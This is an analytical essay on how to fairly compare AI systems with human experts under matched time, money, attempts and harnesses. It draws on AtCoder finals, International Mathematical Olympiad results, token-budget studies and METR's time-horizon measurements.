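AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) gave contestants two days to work on one problem, longer than the year before, with no submissions allowed between 10 pm and 8 am. They had to arrange mirrors, splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, making at most 200 changes. A good solution needed a layout that could be reused for many levels, so contestants had plenty to work out.

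OpenAI's system won easily. A human contestant briefly led on the second day, according to 안's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, an article for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, but the system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score. That ratio is hard to translate into a difference in ability. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes a more useful guess from Dębiak, who thought people would need at least a few more days to match the system, though he stressed that this was difficult to predict.

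The organisers chose a problem that was supposed to favour people, which makes the result more convincing. But it was only one problem, and another might have produced a smaller gap.

Contestants in the algorithm division look for exact solutions, and in the 2026 final they had seven hours to solve five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five. Two of the problems went unsolved by all twelve human contestants, who are among the world's best programmers, so no person solved more than three and the system beat even their pooled score.

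### Crossover times compared

| Comparison | People | Model | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Experts | Best agents of 2024 | Between 2 and 8 hours |
| PaperBench | Best of three people per paper | o1 | About 24 hours |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | Best of twelve finalists | OpenAI's model | Just under 10 hours |
| Anthropic's hiring test | Best applicants | Claude Opus 4.5 | More than 2 hours |
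| Anthropic's training-code task | Estimate for a skilled researcher | Claude Mythos Preview | More than 8 hours, if it exists |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Best of twelve finalists | OpenAI's system | More than two days, if it exists |

Part of the difference between the crossover times in the table comes from the tasks rather than from improvements in the models. The models in RE-Bench and PaperBench were all from about the same period, yet people needed at least three times as long to catch up in PaperBench. The PaperBench participants had to read a research paper before they could write anything useful, and their experiments took time to run.

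The two AtCoder finals are the best pair of results for judging progress, because the contest and the contestants' skill stayed much the same. In 2025 the best programmer overtook the model within ten hours. A year later, no human was ahead of the model at the end of two days. The problems and schedules differed, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two results, but a change in the problem alone is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

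All six comparisons also involve programming, where a model can test its work and try again within minutes, so they provide little evidence about crossover times in work where feedback is slow or expensive.

### Why people gain from extra hours

One explanation for the early results is that people learn a task as they work on it, while a model gets close to its best performance near the start. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Hume says that applicants typically spend half of a two-hour session reading and understanding the problem. The strongest untimed submissions included small compilers, programs that generate the optimised code automatically. An engineer has to understand the chip well before building a compiler, and building one is worth the effort only if there is time to use it.

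But a rising score does not prove that someone is learning. A PaperBench participant who read for seven hours and then met 1% of the requirements every hour would reach 41% after 48 hours without getting faster. People scored almost exactly that. To detect learning, researchers would have to check whether people complete similar tasks more quickly later, or do better on a second paper in the same field.

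Some models fell behind partly because they stopped early. Starace and colleagues observed that every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended its run early, reporting that it was done or had hit a problem it could not solve. The researchers then removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work step by step. With a 12-hour limit, o1's average score over all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Extending the limit to 36 hours raised the average only to 26.0%.

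So o1 lost nearly half of its potential score at 12 hours by stopping early, but that doesn't explain why people pulled ahead later. The model had another 24 hours and made little use of them. Similarly, the blogger who tested GPT-5.4 on Anthropic's hiring test found that it kept ending its turn and continued when told to keep going, but made no further progress for about an hour after reaching 1,347 cycles.

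On the same test, Opus 4.5 was limited partly by a lack of information. It stopped after less than an hour because it had concluded that the chip's memory speed ruled out any further improvement. Most applicants reach the same conclusion. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit. Learning that a better solution existed was more help than an extra hour, so for a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people the same hint.

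The harness mattered at least as much as time. At two hours, moving Opus 4.5 from an ordinary session to Anthropic's harness saved 211 cycles. Another nine and a half hours in that harness saved only 92. The improved harness saved another 124, although that run also took many hours.

A harness that helps one model can hurt another. The changes that nearly doubled o1's score on PaperBench lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Researchers who test several models in the same harness may therefore find different crossover times partly because the prompts suit some models better than others.

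More computation did not always help either. Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCS*, tested models on 156 open-ended computing problems and found that larger reasoning budgets alone did not close the gap to expert solutions. On a problem about packing irregular shapes into a grid, an expert's solution filled 87% of the space and GPT-5's filled 47%. However, they accepted a contest-style problem only if the expert's solution was much better than the best model's, so the size of the gap on those problems is weak evidence of how models compare with experts in programming generally.

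The 2026 AtCoder finals suggest that models can keep improving after the first hour. Two hours into the algorithm final, OpenAI's system had failed several times on the two hardest problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other after nearly six hours and five wrong submissions. The Decoder reports that the system used only a small harness to increase its computation. Dębiak said AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was helpless.

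Selection among people remains the hardest explanation to rule out. It could account for much of the rise between 8 and 32 hours in RE-Bench, and the untimed record on Anthropic's test is the best result from a very large group. PaperBench gives better evidence that individuals keep improving, because the later scores for each paper come from one person. But that person was the one who had done best in the first week, and someone chosen at random might have improved less.

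An experiment could randomly assign experts to spend either 8 or 32 hours on the same task, to separate the benefit of working longer from the benefit of picking the best of several people's results. If one expert with 32 hours usually beat the best of four experts with 8 hours each, working longer would help more than having several people to choose from. Ten 32-hour attempts at each of RE-Bench's seven tasks would take 2,240 hours of expert work, in addition to the existing eight-hour attempts. This would cost about $213,000 at the $95 an hour that GPQA paid its experts.

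## What the model is allowed: time, attempts, tools and compute

Researchers who give people more time must also decide what to allow the model. A model can run for longer, attempt a problem with many copies at once, choose among several answers, or use a scorer to check its answers. Each of these can change its score, and most have no exact human equivalent. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, is a useful case because its rules for people have stayed the same while the conditions for AI systems have changed every year.

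Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad work alone with pen and paper. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems. Graders give up to seven points per problem, so a perfect score is 42. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025) warned that medals are a "fickle metric" for AI. Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the score required depends on how hard people find that year's problems. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other seven.

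### The olympiad results of 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems, for 28 points. People had first translated the problems by hand into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check a proof.

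Google's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, which is 48 times the hour and a half contestants average per problem. PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems* (2024) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that contestants with that much time "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He also expected the systems to become faster.

They did so within a year. In 2025 Google's Gemini, using a reasoning mode called Deep Think, scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. It worked in ordinary language and, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025), kept to the 4.5-hour limit. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. Scientific American reports that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, five of them with perfect scores. Both models therefore scored within the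 contestants' range under the standard time limit.

The rise from 28 to 35 points is a poor measure of progress, however. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated five of the 2025 problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Both models solved the five easier problems and failed the sixth. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, although its proof was a long, tedious case analysis. The 2025 contest showed that models had become much faster, but it had no problem rated between 25 and 50 to test whether they could solve one as hard as AlphaProof had.

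In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), each reported a perfect score of 42. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42. A perfect score is therefore not strictly superhuman, because it ties with the best contestants. No model can outscore the best contestants on this exam in any year when at least one of them solves every problem.

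### What the organisers confirmed

| Year and system | Score | Basis for the score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Google DeepMind | 28 | The company's announcement; a computer can check the Lean proofs | Up to three days per problem |
| 2025, Google DeepMind | 35 | The IMO's president confirmed it | 4.5 hours per session |
| 2025, OpenAI | 35 | Three former medallists graded each proof, according to OpenAI | 4.5 hours per session |
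| 2026, Xiaohongshu | 42 | The company says it sent its solutions to the IMO for grading | A limit of unstated length |
| 2026, Huawei | 42 | The company's announcement | A limit of unstated length |

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed in 2025 that Google DeepMind had earned 35 points. But he said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much compute they had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results, as the mathematician Emily Riehl reports in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The time limit and other conditions are known only from the company's own account.

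OpenAI did not take part in the IMO's official assessment. Other mathematicians can check its model's proofs, which it published, but its claim that the model had two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools also rests on its own account. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader recalls that employees of another company brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

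Xiaohongshu says that at the 2026 IMO, companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and could not intervene while the model worked. The Straits Times takes the contestants' results from the official scoreboard but the models' results from the companies. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article, says that the IMO also graded Huawei's solutions.

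Deedy Das, an investor, also reported perfect scores for four other models that he had tested himself. Jurnalul points out that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those solutions. One of the four models also came from Anthropic. These results are much weaker evidence than a mark from the IMO's own graders.

### Tao's argument about the format

Terence Tao, an IMO gold medalist, argued after the 2025 contest that an AI system's capability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources it gets and with how its developers report the results.

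He asks readers to imagine that the leader of a national team changes the format of the contest. The leader might give the students several days per question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks, algebra software and the internet. The six students might work together and share their failed attempts, while the leader steers them away from unpromising ideas. Each student might write a solution, with the leader submitting only the best one. If none is good enough, the leader might quietly withdraw the team. The students would still have produced every solution, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these formats.

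Choosing the best of several solutions can raise a team's score even if none of its members gets better at mathematics. Suppose each of six students has an independent 40% chance of solving any given problem. One student solves 2.4 of the six problems on average. If the leader can always recognise a correct proof, the team solves each problem with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%, and submits 5.7 correct solutions on average.

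The developers reported several of these changes themselves. In 2024 people rewrote the questions, and the systems had days to work. In 2025 Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, which resembles students working together. Google DeepMind had also given it some general hints on how to approach IMO questions and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, which contestants can study beforehand but can't bring into the exam.

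Limiting a model to 4.5 hours does not make its conditions equal to the students' either. Tao imagines a machine in which months or years pass for the students during a normal exam session. A developer that runs a thousand copies of a model for 4.5 hours gets something similar, although the copies benefit from one another's work only if the system combines it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts these objections in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) but thinks they change the conclusion very little. He argues that AI systems can run many processes at once in real use, so counting it is as fair as letting a person fire many neurons at once. He also thinks that almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly every advantage on Tao's list. On this view, the exact conditions matter mainly for comparing models.

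Similarly, Epoch AI did not find AlphaProof's extra days particularly relevant, because the most interesting question is whether a system can solve such problems at all, and engineers can usually make it faster afterwards. The following year's results fit that expectation, though they came from a different kind of system.

Mowshowitz is right that a system's resources are part of the system, provided that its users get them too. A user can run the same procedure if the model writes 32 proofs and picks one itself, but not if a person with the answer key picks the proof. This condition also counts against the 2024 result, because anyone using AlphaProof on a new problem would have needed someone to translate the problem into Lean.

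But Tao's example of ordinary students does not help evaluate a claim that AI outperforms the best people. That claim requires a comparison with contestants who solved five problems in nine hours and might have solved the sixth in three days. His objection is strongest here, because the developers could give the model more resources while the contestants' stayed fixed.

A single submitted answer can be chosen from many attempts. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, ran publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. Epoch AI explains that for each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament to pick the best. MathArena collected four such answers per problem, so each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem. The project said informally that this selection improved performance significantly.

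### The AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

Both the conditions and the models changed between the olympiad results. To isolate the effect of the conditions, researchers have to test the same model under several sets of conditions. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They liken the usual practice, giving a model a modest number of tokens and one chance to submit, to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

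The main experiment covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The researchers added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

Each model attempted every task in five separate runs. In the main experiment, a run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run became too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if the model kept repeating itself.

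The researchers did all this under two conditions. In one, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on a benchmark with partial credit, its score). In the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
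| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These gains combine both feedback conditions. The two software benchmarks had little room to gain because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget 625 times as large, so that explanation does not apply there. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the model search, revise and check its work, though they can't rule out that their harness was poorly suited to HealthBench.

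On the cybersecurity benchmarks, most models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. On one benchmark of 71 exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Such a score is a lower bound on what a model could do with more tokens, just as a mathematician's result at a four-hour deadline is a lower bound on what they could do with more time.

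The FrontierMath result needs the most caution. McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points. That is less than one and a half tasks, since there were only 12, each worth 8.3 points. They also warn that the newer models may have seen some of these problems in training.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. People taking an exam don't get this feedback. It would let them rule out wrong answers and try others, which is a large advantage when only a few answers are plausible. To compare the higher score with a human baseline, researchers would have to give experts the same feedback and let them keep guessing.

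Even the condition without feedback was more generous than an exam, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, whether or not the model could identify which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

It is fair to give a model feedback when the work itself provides it. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician who writes in Lean learns at once whether a proof is valid. A doctor making a diagnosis or a scholar answering a question about ancient history has no answer key to check.

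McFadyen and colleagues also compared a single model run that used the whole token budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment with people.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
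| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |

Short runs did much better than one long run on the two benchmarks where models answer questions without tools. (For this comparison, HealthBench answers counted as solved if they scored above 0.38.) On tasks that require many steps, the advantage was small and appeared only when the total budget was large enough for each short run to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though with only 12 tasks this could be chance.

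The newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, and this was clearest at large budgets. Testing with a small budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's. The study tested no people, so it doesn't show where any of these curves would cross a human one.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems from Tiers 1–3 to examine whether more attempts always help. If they did, a developer could beat any human score by repeating the test often enough.

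| Number of runs, *k* | Pass@k | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 |

Some earlier research had suggested that pass@k rises by a constant amount with each doubling of *k*, which would eventually bring it to 100%. Here each doubling added about one point less than the one before. Epoch AI expects the total to level off below 50%, although it can't rule out very slow growth beyond that.

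If every problem had been equally hard and the runs independent, two runs would have solved 50% of the problems and 32 runs nearly all of them. GPT-5 actually solved 46% in 32 runs, which is what about 1.8 such runs would achieve. Together, the eight human teams at MIT also did about as well as two independent teams would have. The problems differed, but in both cases most of the extra attempts went into solving the same problems again.

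To look for rare successes, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had ever solved and had GPT-5 try each another 100 times. It solved none. That rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 would solve with a bit more luck, but it does not prove that the ten were impossible for it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It would then succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, so 132 attempts would have only a 12% chance of including a success.

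Adding a new tool helped more than adding runs. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, scored slightly lower with one run, at 27%, but reached 49% with 16. It solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, compared with one for all 32 runs of GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, since some problems require adapting obscure results. The MIT teams could also search the internet, so their conditions were closer to ChatGPT Agent's than to GPT-5's.

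Epoch AI points out that the 29% from a single run is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to use the model. Pass@32 is more useful as a forecast, because if a model sometimes solves a problem, its successors will probably solve it reliably.

### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can affect its score more than the number of tokens or attempts it is allowed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, gives two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can read at one time. A long game produces more text than a model can easily handle.

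Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point gap does not reflect any improvement in the model. The gap may also correspond to a fairly small difference in play. If the squared scoring rule from the benchmark's launch still applied and Astra finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it used 26% more actions than the human reference player.

The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because none of them gets special software. For a comparison with people, the higher score is arguably the relevant one, because people have their own ways of keeping track of a long game and a customer who buys the model could also use OpenAI's features. That would not hold if the harness contained information about the games, since the human players saw them for the first time. Even a score of 99.9% would not show that Astra is superhuman in the strict sense,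 because at launch the reference was the second-best first-time player.

### Ways to match the two sides' budgets

Equal clock time is the simplest rule to apply and the easiest for a developer to exploit, since running more copies of a model costs money but takes no extra time. Equal money prevents this by counting the cost of every copy. The two rules can produce opposite winners. In an example with invented numbers, an expert costs $100 an hour, and an AI system that runs many copies of a model and picks one answer costs $1,000 an hour. The system could win if each side gets one hour but lose if each gets $1,000, which buys ten hours of the expert's time.

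| Time | Expert's score | Expert's cost | System's score | System's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 5% | $40 | 30% | $400 |
| 4 hours | 40% | $400 | 60% | $4,000 |
| 40 hours | 70% | $4,000 | – | – |

With four hours each, the system scores 60% and the expert 40%. With $400 each, the expert gets four hours and the system gets 24 minutes, so the expert leads by 40% to 30%. With $4,000 each, the expert leads by 70% to 60%. The system is the better choice for a company with a deadline this afternoon, and the expert is better for one with a fixed budget and a free week.

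If the price of the system then falls to $100 an hour, $400 buys four hours of either, and the system wins under both rules even though neither side's ability has changed. A comparison based on money therefore needs a date and can become outdated faster than one based on time. It should also include the cost of checking the answers, which could be high if the system is often wrong. In Mercor's study of accountants, the model was faster and far cheaper, so the choice of rule made no difference.

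Matching the number of attempts is hard because a model can start the same problem afresh 32 times, while a person remembers the first try. The nearest human equivalent to 32 runs is 32 people, who differ in their training as well as their luck. An attempt also isn't a fixed unit, since one run may last seconds or days, and a person discards many ideas before writing down an answer. METR handled this in RE-Bench by fixing the total hours and choosing the length of each run, so that shorter runs meant more attempts. A study that reports attempts should at least compare a single run with a typical individual, and a pooled model score with a pooled human score.

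A fourth approach gives each side as much as it can use and compares the plateaus. This suits claims about the limits of human ability, because it does not matter that one side needs minutes and the other weeks. It requires a rule for deciding when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues used the gain from the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

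This gives the number of points a tenfold increase would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. They called growth weak if it was below one point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. GPT-5's growth over 32 runs would not count as weak, because the last doubling added four solved problems out of 290, or 1.4 points, which is a rate of nearly five points per tenfold increase.

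Human studies are too small to apply such a strict rule. In a contest with 23 problems, one extra solution adds 4.3 points to a team's score, so researchers could not detect a gain of 0.3 points for one team. Reaching the plateau would also take many expert hours, because each doubling adds as many hours as all those before it. A study that stops earlier can still report how much the last doubling added for the experts and for the model. If the experts gained ten points between their fourth and eighth hours while the model gained one from twice the tokens, the model's lead after eight hours doesn't reliably show who would be ahead after sixteen.

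## Measuring how long tasks take people

Most of the studies so far gave people a fixed time budget and compared their scores with a model's. METR also times people until they finish a task, then checks whether a model can complete the same task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The resulting measure, the time horizon, has become one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress.

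### From human times to a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the one program file from a list of four file names. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour if the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. Making a program 30 times faster at testing financial trades takes about eight hours.

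METR times skilled people as they attempt each task. The task's human time is the geometric mean, an average on a logarithmic scale, of how long the successful attempts took. For attempts of 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. A model then attempts the task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has partial scores, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. It treats the seven RE-Bench tasks as eight-hour tasks and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

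METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The formula is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, *h*, is the time horizon at 50%, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20% of its attempts at tasks that take them 8 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones. Its 50% horizon, where the odds are even, is halfway between these task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and β is 1. The formula predicts that the model will complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks.

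Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An employer who needs work done reliably should therefore look at the 80% horizon. Both horizons are based on how long tasks take people, and the method does not account for how long they take the model.

METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for models by the same amount whenever the time people need doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

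### Whom METR timed

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample is very small and biased towards METR's peers. The number of people per task is certainly small. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts at each task, not all of them successful.

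In the first version, people succeeded in 95% of attempts at tasks that take seconds, but in only 51% of attempts (286 of 558) at longer ones. METR calculates human times from the successful attempts alone. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, for the same reason that censoring does when a test has a deadline.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish it, one in 2 hours and the other in 4.5, and the other two give up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 3 hours. If the people who gave up would have needed 12 hours each, the geometric mean for all four would be 6 hours. A model that completes the task would then get credit for a 3-hour task instead of a 6-hour one, so leaving out failures lowers the model's measured horizon.

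The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, so it would be worth having someone else repeat it, but we would expect an increase. A second possible bias would arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest participants. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, which could distort the growth rate as well as the horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

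Familiarity with the work can matter more than either bias. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer between about 50 minutes and 3 hours. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

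This was a small set of tasks, and most of METR's other tasks do not depend on knowing a particular codebase, so the ratio may not apply to them. But a time horizon measured against newcomers may mislead a company that wants to know whether a model can replace its own engineers.

### Estimated times for the longest tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the other 26. Across the whole set, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the human times came from an expert's judgement instead of timed attempts. Estimates are therefore most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models.

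Errors in time estimates can distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Models' horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may be because the annotators' estimates for the easiest issues were especially short compared with how long METR's contractors took. Such underestimates would make weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look too fast.

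*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same method to a machine-learning benchmark for which nobody timed people. A language model estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help. The resulting trend fits a single curve well, but that doesn't show the estimates are right. If every estimate were double the true time, the curve would fit equally well and every horizon would also be double its true length.

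Whether people can use AI also affects the comparison. METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench tasks, which probably shortened the time they took and therefore the models' time horizons. The researcher imagined for WeirdML works without language models.

ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if its human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. The true value of a reported 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

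### Horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – |
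| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

The first five rows come from METR's January release. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had since corrected a modelling mistake, and that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can make a larger difference. When METR moved from its original tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

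The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the best models can do most of the tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR has to see it fail enough tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR could measure. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's caution that results at this level are noisy. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had.

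In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

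The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon rises, but the trend stays much the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however human times were treated. The doubling time depends more on the period measured. In METR's January release, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

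### Why a 16-hour horizon is not a superhuman score

A model's 16-hour horizon leaves open how many tasks of that length people would complete, which depends on how much time they have.

Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 such tasks, and a typical expert with ample time would complete 80. About half of the expert's successes would take longer than 16 hours, so an expert stopped after 16 hours would complete about 40. The model would lead 50 to 40 at 16 hours but trail 80 to 50 if the expert had ample time. If the expert could complete no more than 45 however much time they had, the model would stay ahead, even though its horizon would be the same as in the first case.

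Even a lead over the typical expert would not make the model superhuman in the strict sense, since the best expert might finish nearly all 100 tasks within 16 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure whose work is better, because METR counts any solution that meets a task's pass mark as a success. If a task requires a program to run 30 times faster, a solution that is 31 times faster counts the same as one that is 100 times faster.

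*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's success rate with people's at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50%. This is a better test of human-level ability, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. However, METR has given its human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

The results of this comparison depend heavily on those success rates. The title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which discusses the same approach, shows how extreme they can be. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. Better human data could therefore reverse the verdict on the same model. The post's estimate of when models reach human level would change less, from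 early to late 2026.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the gap can be large. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. If we use the ranges' logarithmic midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, far less than the work week reported for GPT-6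 Astra.

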